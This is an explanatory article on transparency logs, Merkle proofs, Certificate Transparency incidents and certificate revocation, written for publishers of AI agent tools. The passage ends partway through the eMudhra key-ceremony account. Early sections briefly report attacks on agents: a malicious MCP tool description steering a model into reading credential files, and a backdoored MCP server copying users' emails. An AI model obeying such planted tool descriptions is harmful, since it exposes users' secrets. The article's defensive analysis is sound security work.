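# Transparency logs, key revocation and compromise recovery for publishers of AI agent tools

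## What a tool publisher can lose, and how an append-only log works

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can only be added, built so that outsiders can detect any change or removal. Engineers first used such logs more than a decade ago to record the certificates that identify websites, and several software ecosystems now use them to record releases. They may also be useful for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides what to do next and calls other software, its tools, to do it. Agents load many of these tools from online registries, which identify a publisher only by a signing key, a GitHub account, a domain name or an automated build system. An attacker who steals or hijacks one of these can publish under the victim's name. A log helps people notice this, but undoing the damage requires other mechanisms, chiefly revocation (declaring a key, certificate,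 token or release invalid before it would have expired) and key rotation (replacing a key so that users' software trusts the new one and stops trusting the old one).

### Servers, registries and what a client takes on trust

The main standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and donated to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to an AI application. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, which the model reads when choosing what to call. A local server runs on the user's machine, while a remote one runs on the publisher's infrastructure and the application knows only its address. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, show that a tool's description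 alone, without malicious code, can steer a model into reading files of credentials. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026.

A tool registry lists tools or servers under publisher names and records where clients can get them. A client is software that fetches, checks and runs a tool, such as an agent application or a package manager. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced an official MCP Registry as a primary source that other registries could build on. The official registry holds descriptions and pointers but no code. For example, the entry for a weather server might point to a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Marketplaces copy the entries and add ratings or make their own selection. A company can also run a private sub-registry to control which servers its AI tools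 may use, as Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documentation suggests. A namespace is the part of a name that belongs to one publisher. In the official registry, io.github.alice belongs to the GitHub user alice, and com.example belongs to whoever controls example.com.

Suppose an agent application installs io.github.alice/weather-server. The name shows that whoever published the entry could log in as alice on GitHub or act for her through a build system at the time. It doesn't show that Alice wrote the code or that the account was still hers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the registry also checks the npm package for a matching server name, but whoever uploads the package writes that field. npm separately checks its own account holder, and a marketplace may have copied the entry. The application therefore relies on Alice still controlling her credentials, and on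 two or three services reporting honestly what she published. It usually has no other source of information about Alice.

A client can check less when a tool runs on a remote server. The publisher's machine answers each call afresh, so the client has no file to compare, and the protocol allows the list of tools to change over time. A log of releases can show what a package contained on a given day, but not what a remote server answered.

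### Five kinds of compromise

The simplest theft is of a long-lived key or token, such as a signing key on a laptop or an upload password saved in a build system. Anyone with a copy can publish new versions of every tool the credential covers, from any machine, for as long as the registry accepts it. Alice still has her account or her domain, so she can withdraw the credential and install another once she learns of the theft. But the theft is hard to notice, because copying a key leaves the original in place. Credentials can also leak publicly. Li and Gao found that configuration examples on the registry mcp.so could expose server owners' tokens, and that an attacker could use those tokens to plant malicious tool descriptions in an otherwise harmless server.

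Someone who hijacks Alice's account, by phishing her password or stealing her logged-in session, can change its settings as well as publish as her. They can issue new tokens, change the recovery address and remove her co-maintainers. Alice may be unable to log in at all, and would then have to recover the account through the support desk of the company that hosts it, which may not be the registry. The namespace io.github.alice, for example, depends on a GitHub login, so the registry's staff can take down a bad entry but cannot restore her account.

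Many projects now release through a build pipeline, an automated job on a service such as GitHub Actions that turns the source code into a package and uploads it. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named pipeline, which proves its identity with a short-lived token instead of a stored password. An attacker who gets their own code to run inside the pipeline can publish releases that come from the right repository and carry a valid signature. Alice keeps her accounts and can shut the pipeline down, repair it and publish a clean version. But there may be no stolen password to cancel, and her users cannot tell from the signatures which releases were bad, so she has to name each one.

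A stranger can also take over a publisher's name without any break-in, by claiming it after a domain registration expires or a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account. The stranger then passes every ownership check, because they do own the name, and can publish to everyone whose software still points at the old address. Li and Gao describe one form, redirection hijacking, in which a registry still lists a GitHub link after its owner has moved and an attacker claims the abandoned name. They trace the weakness to registries that do not keep checking who owns the links they list. The former owner has no credential to revoke, and may have no claim to the name under the rules of GitHub or the domain registrar. She can ask the registry to freeze the entry, and she can start again under a new name, but existing clients will not be set up to use it.

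An intruder or a dishonest employee may also take control of the registry or the log itself. An attacker who controls a registry can attach any file to any publisher's name, and can serve the bad file to one victim while everyone else, including Alice, gets the good one. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda considers a similar service, a directory where people look up each other's encryption keys, and judges that targeted fakes would have "little-to-no chance of detection" if the directory kept no log. The attack doesn't compromise Alice's own key or account, which helps if clients check her signature against a key they learned earlier. If they rely on the registry for her key, she can do little except warn people through other channels.

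This list leaves out one danger, a publisher releasing malicious code under its own name, because it involves no theft. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over 15 versions before its publisher added a backdoor that copied users' emails to an outside server. Every release came from the rightful holder of the name, so no identity check would have flagged the bad one.

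### Prevention, detection, revocation and recovery

Defenders have four separate tasks, and a system that handles one well may do nothing for the rest. Prevention keeps an attacker from publishing, for instance through two-factor login or keys that cannot leave a hardware device. Detection means that someone who can act on a bad release learns of it. Revocation declares that a stolen key or bad release should no longer be trusted, and it works only if clients check for that declaration. Recovery means regaining control of the tool's name and returning clients to good releases, including on machines that installed the bad one before anyone knew.

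Suppose Alice's token leaks on a Monday. The attacker publishes a malicious release on Tuesday, Alice finds out on Friday, and the registry removes the release on Saturday. A marketplace that refreshes its copy once a day keeps offering it until Sunday, and an agent that checks for updates only at start-up keeps running it until somebody restarts the machine the following Wednesday. The exposure window is the time from a malicious release until clients stop fetching and running it, which here is eight days. A log might have cut the three days Alice took to discover the release to an hour, but it would not have prevented the leak or made the marketplace or the agent update sooner.

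*RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for the second version of the web's certificate log, makes the same division. It states that logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance" and leaves what a victim does next to existing business procedures.

### Building the tree

The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* that if clients looked up each download in a central database of releases and their fingerprints, they would have to trust the database, which an insider or an intruder could edit. A log removes most of the need for that trust by using a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces the whole list to one short value that changes if any entry changes.

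The building block is a hash function, usually SHA-256. It turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. Let an entry be a line of text with a tool's name, its version number and the SHA-256 hash of the package. The log hashes each entry into a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. With || for joining two strings of bytes, the rules are:

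- leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
- node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The first byte distinguishes leaves from nodes. Without it, someone could join the two 32-byte hashes beneath a node and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry. That entry's leaf hash would equal the node's hash, so the log would appear to contain an entry that no one added.

Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. Write L0 to L7 for the leaf hashes, N01 for the node above L0 and L1, and so on upwards:

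```
                root
             /        \
        N0123          N4567
        /   \          /   \
     N01     N23    N45     N67
     / \     / \    / \     / \
    L0 L1   L2 L3  L4 L5   L6 L7
```

Now a client has downloaded Alice's release, which is entry d5, and wants evidence that the log contains it. The client already has the root hash. The log sends three more hashes, L4, N67 and N0123, which together form the inclusion proof. The client then computes:

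1. L5 = SHA-256(0x00 || d5), from the release it holds
2. N45 = SHA-256(0x01 || L4 || L5)
3. N4567 = SHA-256(0x01 || N45 || N67)
4. root = SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || N4567)

If the last result equals the root hash it already had, d5 is in the log. If the attacker had altered one character of the entry, L5 would be different, and so would every hash computed from it. To forge a proof for an absent entry, the attacker would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

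Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of eight (2^3) entries needs three hashes. A log of 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. To rebuild the root itself, a client would have to fetch about 34 gigabytes of leaf hashes. The number of entries need not be a power of two. The tree splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, so seven entries divide into four and three, and the tree's shape depends only on the number of entries.

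### Showing that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a particular root hash, but every new entry produces a new root. Someone who saved the root last week needs to know that today's log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order. A consistency proof shows this, again with a handful of hashes.

Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries, with N0123 on the left of the tree and N45 on the right. The log now has eight entries and sends the reader N45, N67 and N0123. The reader first computes SHA-256(0x01 || N0123 || N45) and compares it with the saved root, which confirms that these two hashes represent the old six entries. The reader then combines N45 with N67 to get N4567, combines N0123 with N4567, and compares the result with the new root. Both computations use the same N0123 and N45. If the operator had rewritten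 d2 in the meantime, N0123 would have changed and one of the comparisons would fail. Laurie and colleagues give an upper bound on the length of such a proof, which works out to 31 hashes for a log of about a billion entries.

All this assumes that readers keep old roots. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a page on a site for people who build logs, warns that if no one has a record of earlier roots, an operator could alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree undetected. Operators therefore publish each root in a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root hash (called a signed tree head in Certificate Transparency, the web's certificate log system). If an operator signs two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, the signatures prove its misconduct.

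### Monitors, witnesses and the split view

If clients require an inclusion proof, an attacker who controls the registry must put the malicious release in the log, where everyone can see it, or clients will reject it. The scheme then depends on someone checking the log. A monitor is a program that reads new log entries and alerts the owner of a name or key to unexpected ones. Alice, or a service acting for her, runs one that raises an alarm at any release under io.github.alice that she did not make.

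A monitor has to download every entry, even if it is watching only one name. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that search results are complete. A dishonest operator could answer Alice's query with her genuine releases and leave out the forged one. Valsorda thinks downloading everything is manageable for a small key directory, and even for Go's database of software modules, but a real problem at the scale of web certificates. He and others are working on a design called Verifiable Indexes, which would let a log prove that its search results are complete.

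A cleverer option for the operator is to keep two logs, showing the victim one that contains the malicious release and Alice's monitor one that omits it. This is called a split view. Both logs have valid inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and operator signatures, so neither the victim nor the monitor can detect the problem alone. They would have to compare checkpoints with each other, and they probably have no contact.

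Witnesses do the comparing for them. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint after verifying that the log has only grown. Running one can take very few resources, since it stores only the latest checkpoint it has seen from each log and asks for a consistency proof before it signs the next. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness that countersigns a checkpoint asserts that, at a stated time, its root hash was that of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had observed. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, pointed out that a countersignature does not rule out a split view and shows only that the operator did not present one to that witness.

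Clients therefore require signatures from several witnesses. Valsorda's key directory names three witnesses and requires signatures from two of them. Any two pairs of the three share a witness, so the operator could get enough signatures for two conflicting histories only if some witness signed both. A threshold that is too low removes this protection. With ten witnesses and a requirement of three, the operator could show one history to three of them and another to the remaining seven, and no witness would have signed both. Valsorda's remedy for that arrangement is to give monitors countersignatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight must include at least one of the three that signed the history shown to the victim.

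Even an operator unwilling to risk showing a monitor a false history can hide a malicious entry by showing an old copy of the log, from before the entry was added. Valsorda's first version had no defence against this. He later noted that monitors should check the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures and treat a log that has gone too long without an update as suspect.

### What a log does not do

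A log accepts malicious entries. If an attacker with Alice's token publishes a poisoned weather server, the log records it like any other release, and the client receives a valid inclusion proof for it. As Transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." It would be a mistake for an agent application to show its user a green tick based on that proof, because the proof establishes only that the operator cannot later deny or hide the entry.

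The proof also does not show that an entry is the latest one for its name. An attacker who controls a registry could hand out Alice's version 1.1, which has a known security hole, after she has replaced it with 1.2, and the proof for 1.1 would still be valid. Revocation has the same problem. If Alice adds an entry that revokes a stolen key, a client that sees only the older entry introducing the key cannot tell from that entry's proof that the key was later revoked. Clients therefore need another way to learn which entries are current.

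A log helps only if someone reads it. Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. Any competent stranger can monitor some logs, such as the one for USB Armory, a small security computer. That log records the source code and build tools behind each firmware release, so anyone can repeat the build and see whether the result matches. Ordinary tool releases are harder for strangers to check. They can see that version 1.2.1 of Alice's server appeared at three in the morning, but only Alice knows whether she published it. Trail of Bits argues for automatic alerts because an attacker can hide the other traces of a compromised release, such as build records, and people may take a long time to notice them. If an alert reaches Alice a week late, she can still learn from it which versions to disown, but agents may have been running them all week.

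## Certificate Transparency: the web's log of certificates since 2013

When a browser opens a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. Certificate authorities (CAs) sign these statements, and every browser has a list of the CAs it trusts. Any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, so an intruder at a single CA can impersonate almost any website. This happened in the summer of 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA.

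### The DigiNotar break-in

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder got into the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, worked through the internal network to the machines that issued certificates, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, after they repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. They revoked the false certificates they could find and by the end of the month believed the incident was over, but they had missed one for google.com and its subdomains.

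For weeks in August, someone used that certificate to pose as Google and intercept users' traffic. The investigators found 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. The figure is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never made this check.

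The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user reported a Chrome warning on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, beyond the standard one for all sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records and had deleted or altered some of those records. Without a reliable list of what to revoke, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

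Google had no way to look up which certificates existed for its own name, and the only records were on machines the intruder controlled. A public log that nobody can edit unnoticed would have helped with both problems. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to incidents like this.

### From precertificate to browser

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the procedure in a specification better known as RFC 6962. *RFC 9162* formally replaced it in 2021, but Chrome's rules for logs still refer to the original. Suppose Alice, who owns example.com, asks a CA for a certificate:

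1. The CA checks that Alice controls the domain and prepares a precertificate. This has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA's signature on it counts as a commitment, so signing a false precertificate is as serious as issuing a false certificate.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a CA it recognises, but does not check whether Alice asked for the certificate.
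3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to include the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to Alice.
5. When someone visits example.com, the browser checks the timestamps against the logs' public keys, which it already has. If there are too few valid ones, it refuses the connection.
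6. In the meantime, each log adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs the new root, and monitors pick up the entry.

The precertificate is needed because the timestamps have to go inside the certificate, but the logs can't issue them until they receive the certificate's contents. There are other ways to deliver timestamps to a browser, but most web servers don't support them.

A timestamp is weaker than an inclusion proof. It shows only that the log's operator promised to add the entry, and the browser does not wait to confirm that the entry was added. The designers accepted this so that CAs could issue certificates without waiting for the logs to add them. Even if the operator is honest, an attacker can use a false certificate for up to a day before it appears in the public log. A dishonest operator could sign the timestamp and never publish the entry. Browsers therefore require timestamps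 from more than one log, so that an attacker would need several logs to omit the entry.

### Why certificate authorities log

A CA that has issued a false certificate, or an intruder who controls a CA, has a strong incentive not to log the certificate. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, argued in agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) that the system works only if browsers reject unlogged certificates.

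Google's *Certificate Transparency* lists the stages in which Google introduced this requirement. From January 2015 Chrome required logging for extended validation certificates, a premium type, and removed their special status if the CA had not logged them. From June 2016 it rejected unlogged new certificates from Symantec, then a CA. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple began enforcing a similar rule that year. Visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate now get a full-page warning, so certificates from a CA that doesn't log them are useless to most websites. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* advises the owner of an affected site to ask the CA for a replacement.

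The new rules coincided with a jump of about 65% in the logs' daily growth. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, counted an average of 4.7 million new records a day in the main logs from January to May 2018 and 7.8 million a day from June to late October. The counts include duplicates, since CAs submit each certificate to several logs.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. According to DigiCert, a large CA, Chrome has also made logging compulsory for publicly trusted certificates, so customers who want to keep a certificate out of the logs after 1 June 2026 need a private CA that browsers do not trust by default.

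Chrome downloads a fresh list of approved logs every day. If its newest copy is more than 70 days old, the check fails open, meaning Chrome stops requiring timestamps. Otherwise, an old browser whose list lacked the newer logs would block legitimate sites. As a result, a machine cut off from updates for more than ten weeks loses the protection without its user doing anything.

Ayer credits the logs with exposing several untrustworthy CAs that browsers then dropped. The logs also reveal honest mistakes. In June 2023, Cert Spotter found certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, that did not match their precertificates. Let's Encrypt had to revoke them and publish an incident report. Ayer defended this strictness on agwa.name, arguing that malicious CAs could also exploit an exception for CAs that say they made a mistake.

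### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A false certificate can also sit in a public log for a long time without its victim noticing. Millions of devices use the address 1.1.1.1, where the internet company Cloudflare runs a service that translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 who could also intercept a user's traffic could pose as the service and send that user to the wrong sites.

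Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina CA, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had made them for internal testing and had entered the wrong IP addresses. It revoked five within about half an hour, but left others valid for weeks or months. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

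All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find them because it operates logs and sells alerts based on them. It gave three reasons for missing them. First, its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Second, its filtering was too crude for a company with so many names and certificates, and staff could not keep up with reviewing the results by hand. Third, it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy.

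Outsiders were the first to notice the certificates, and one posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability programme. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) lists three certificates that were still valid that day. Cloudflare declared an incident about an hour after its team saw the message, Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the following morning.

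Luck also played a part. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included it. Cloudflare found out only because Fina logged the certificates. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 is not a browser and does not require timestamps, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well against it.

### How much monitors miss

Domain owners could in theory watch the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 this meant downloading at least 28 gigabytes a day, even from the smallest set of logs that would cover every certificate Chrome accepted. Most owners rely instead on monitoring services that copy the logs and let people search them.

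Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018 by searching each for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. They combined the results into a reference list and found that each service had missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the certificates on it. The true rates may be higher, because the list omits any certificate that all five missed. In a smaller test, the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew what should appear. Four services returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's was still missing 21 in early February, three to four weeks after the researchers had obtained them.

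Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, repeated the exercise over time. From 25 January to 16 March 2020 they searched six services every day for the certificates of about 4,000 randomly chosen domains, and collected 964,050 different certificates. They found that the services had missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of them. These figures count a certificate even if it was absent for only a day or two. The number that a service never returned during the whole trial gives a different picture:

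| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Most of SSLMate's misses came from searches that returned an error message, so a user would have known that something was wrong. Entrust and Facebook omitted certificates without showing an error. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 results per search, and Facebook lost certificates when the results ran over several pages. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for the ordinary spelling would not have found it.

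These measurements are several years old, and the researchers reported the bugs to the services. They also tested only searches, not the email alerts that many owners use instead. The evidence on speed is more encouraging. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) reports that the median delay before Censys picked up a new certificate was short for most logs and within the 24-hour merge delay for all of them. However, Sun and colleagues found that some certificates had taken Censys up to 15 days in 2020.

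An owner can reduce the risk by using two or more monitors and comparing their results. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes tests that could show a hired monitor was at fault if it raised no alarm and the owner discovers a false certificate in use. Ordinary Certificate Transparency has no such mechanism. It makes logs produce evidence of their own behaviour, but the owner has to trust the monitor when it reports nothing.

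### When the logs themselves fail

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter detected that the contents of a log named Yeti 2022 did not match the root its operator had signed. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that a single bit had flipped in the hash of one of more than 65 million entries, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed a root based on the damaged hash. It couldn't sign a corrected root for the same number of entries without contradicting the first, and it couldn't find a certificate that would produce the damaged hash, so the log had to stop accepting certificates.

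Websites and their visitors noticed nothing, because the browser rules allow for failed logs. Only one of a certificate's timestamps has to come from a log that is still in good standing when the browser checks it. The others can come from logs that have since failed, provided those logs were approved when they issued the timestamps. Browser makers even applied this rule to a log whose private key was compromised in 2020. When a later log in the same series developed unrecoverable errors, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) told most site operators that they didn't need to do anything.

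In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen ended the log's use, and only one was a security breach. In six cases a log never added a certificate it had promised to include, and in five it added one too late. Five others were outages lasting several days, and four involved signed roots that contradicted each other. Ayer attributes most of the failures to two design choices. Logs issued timestamps before they had stored the entries, and many kept their data in databases that were hard to repair.

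A deliberate split view would also produce contradictory roots. Topletz (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported that a log run by the security company Venafi had accidentally published inconsistent roots after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. Laurie, Langley and Kasper had expected everyone who used a log to exchange signed roots with others, a practice known as gossip, but left the method to a later document. Volunteers have partly filled this gap by running ct-honeybee, a small program that fetches each log's current root and uploads it to a public collection point. SSLMate, Ayer's company, released it in 2017, and people around the world began running it.

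Chrome relies mainly on Google's own checks of the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that tests in near real time whether logs are available, include the certificates they promised to add and remain consistent. Google also audits timestamps that Chrome has encountered, to see whether the logs published those certificates. It cited this auditing when it dropped its rule that every certificate needed a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. These checks make a split view risky for a log operator, but Chrome does not require countersignatures from witnesses.

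### Cheaper logs built from tiles

Running a log became expensive as certificates multiplied. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. Let's Encrypt had split its logs into six-month parts, but each part still took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload the servers. Operators could prevent this by limiting download speeds, but monitors then took longer to find false certificates. The expense also discouraged other organisations from running logs, and the requirement for independent operators depends on them doing so.

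In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed a log design that is cheaper to run. It is specified in the Static CT API, and Sunlight is one of the programs that implement it. The log stores its tree in small files called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or certificates. Because a full tile never changes, ordinary file storage and web caches can serve it to many readers. Older logs had to compute each proof on request, whereas a reader of a tile-based log fetches the relevant tiles and assembles the proof itself.

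The new logs also wait to return a timestamp until they have added the certificate to the tree. This takes slightly longer but removes the gap between promising to publish a certificate and publishing it, which caused many of the failures Ayer counted. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the merge delay for these logs cannot exceed one minute. Errors can still occur. In July 2025 the Chrome team found tiles missing from one of Cloudflare's new logs, and Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, withdrew the company's application to have that group of logs approved.

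Chrome began accepting applications from tile-based logs in April 2025, but at first it required certificates to have one timestamp from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, gave two main reasons: the new software was largely untested, and monitors that could not yet read the new format would have missed certificates that appeared only in the new logs. In November 2025 he proposed dropping the requirement because many of the major monitors could by then read the format. He estimated that the change could reach all Chrome users by mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its old logs and scheduled their shutdown for the end of February 2026.

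In February 2026 Google announced plans for a separate list of trusted CAs for certificates that can resist attack by quantum computers. The new list will run alongside the existing one.

### Few browsers, few authorities, one claim

Certificate Transparency had the advantage that a few companies could force CAs to log their certificates. According to agwa.name, only Apple and Chrome publish lists of approved logs, and Firefox and Edge use Chrome's. When these companies changed their rules, CAs had to comply or lose access to most of the web's users. Enforcement is much weaker elsewhere, for example in the software that connects to 1.1.1.1. Some phone apps have tried to enforce logging with third-party code that uses Chrome's list. DigiCert warned that these apps could break from July 2026 unless their developers switched to Chrome's own library.

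There were also few organisations that had to comply. Li and colleagues found 386 root certificates across the lists of trusted CAs kept by Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple in 2018. Logs accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised CA, so this short list also protects them from spam. Anyone can generate millions of their own certificates, and Ayer knew of no similar public log that would accept them.

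Finally, each entry states only that a particular key belongs to a particular domain. To check it, Alice needs only an up-to-date record of the certificates she has requested, not knowledge of the CA's systems or the ability to read code. Any other certificate for her domain is a mistake or an attack. An entry recording a new version of an agent tool would be harder to judge, since Alice may have meant to publish that version without knowing that someone had tampered with her build pipeline.

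## The eMudhra key compromise of October 2026: how certificate revocation reaches clients

Certificate Transparency makes a false certificate visible, but revocation is meant to stop clients from accepting it. Revocation was severely tested in October 2026, after a researcher known as Wayne found that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, and use them to forge a certificate for any website.

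The keys belonged to intermediate authorities. A CA keeps its root key offline as far as possible and uses it to sign certificates for a few intermediates, whose keys sign website certificates day to day. Clients have a list of trusted CAs' root keys, and they accept a site's certificate if they can follow the signatures through an intermediate to a root on that list.

### Lists, status checks and early expiry

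The oldest way to cancel a certificate is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a file of revoked serial numbers that the CA signs and publishes. Each certificate can include the web address of the list that covers it. Some lists are megabytes in size, so browsers stopped downloading them during page loads. A saved copy can also be badly out of date, because industry rules let a list of revoked website certificates stay valid for up to ten days and a list of revoked intermediate certificates for up to twelve months.

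The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The client sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the CA and gets back a signed answer. This slows the connection and reveals to the CA which sites people visit. CAs' servers sometimes go down, and browsers failed open, connecting anyway if no answer came, so that an outage at a CA would not block every site that used it. But an attacker who can present a false certificate to a user is already intercepting the user's traffic and can block the query too, so the browser accepts the certificate. A website can fetch the answer in advance and attach it to the connection, which is called stapling, but an impostor's server leaves it out.

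OCSP is in decline. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory in March 2024. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP servers in August 2025. Chrome had stopped making OCSP queries for most certificates in 2012, and desktop Firefox stopped for the most common type of certificate in 2025.

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and push them to users in the background. Google's CRLSets are small lists for blocking certificates in an emergency, and they contain only a fraction of all revocations. Mozilla's OneCRL does the same job for intermediate certificates. Mozilla's more ambitious system, CRLite, covers website certificates. It marks which certificates in the public logs appear on CAs' revocation lists and compresses the result into a file small enough to send to every desktop user. Firefox can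 then look up a certificate on the user's own machine, so there is no query for an attacker to block. All three systems protect only the browser that receives their data, so a Python script on the same laptop gets no benefit.

The other approach is to make certificates expire so quickly that revocation hardly matters. The maximum lifetime of a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and the Forum's schedule reduces it to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days. The rules don't require revocation information for these, since a thief who copies the website's key can use it for about six days at most.

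Short certificate lifetimes don't help if the thief has an intermediate's key, because the thief can sign new certificates with any dates. The same key can also sign OCSP responses stating that the forgeries are good. Clients are safe only if they learn that the intermediate is no longer valid. Otherwise they remain exposed until it expires, which in eMudhra's case would have been April 2040.

### Private keys that fit in one byte

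The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains how. An elliptic-curve private key is a whole number, d. The matching public key, which anyone can read in the certificate, is the point

d × G

with G standing for a published starting point that is the same for every user of the curve. The multiplication is repeated addition: the result is the sum of d copies of G under the curve's own rules. Computing d × G is easy. Nobody knows a practical way to get back to d if it is a random 384-bit number, as it should have been on the curve eMudhra used, because there are about 10^115 possibilities.

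eMudhra's eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Each fits in a single byte, so an attacker needed only to compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. The certificates looked normal in every other respect, and they passed all the usual checks of format and structure. According to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, the flaw survived two independent audits.

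Wayne demonstrated the problem without publishing the keys. The researcher used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", and anyone could check the signatures against the public certificates (Jackson, 2026, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*).

Six of the intermediates could issue website certificates and two could issue code-signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a program. Another CA, Sectigo, had issued its own certificates for all eight keys in May 2025. This is called cross-signing, and it lets a newer CA's certificates work on clients that trust only the older one. Because of it, a client could trace a forged certificate to either eMudhra's root or Sectigo's, so removing eMudhra's root would not protect a client that still trusted Sectigo's.

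### What went wrong at the key ceremony

CAs follow a scripted procedure, called a key ceremony, to create important keys inside a hardware security module, a device designed to keep keys from leaking. eMudhra held this ceremony on 30 April 2025. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanations to Mozilla and Google. eMudhra planned to send the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe because some customers required their data to stay in particular regions. Staff therefore added a rehearsal to the usual script, in which they encrypted each new key for transport, decrypted it and loaded it back into the module.

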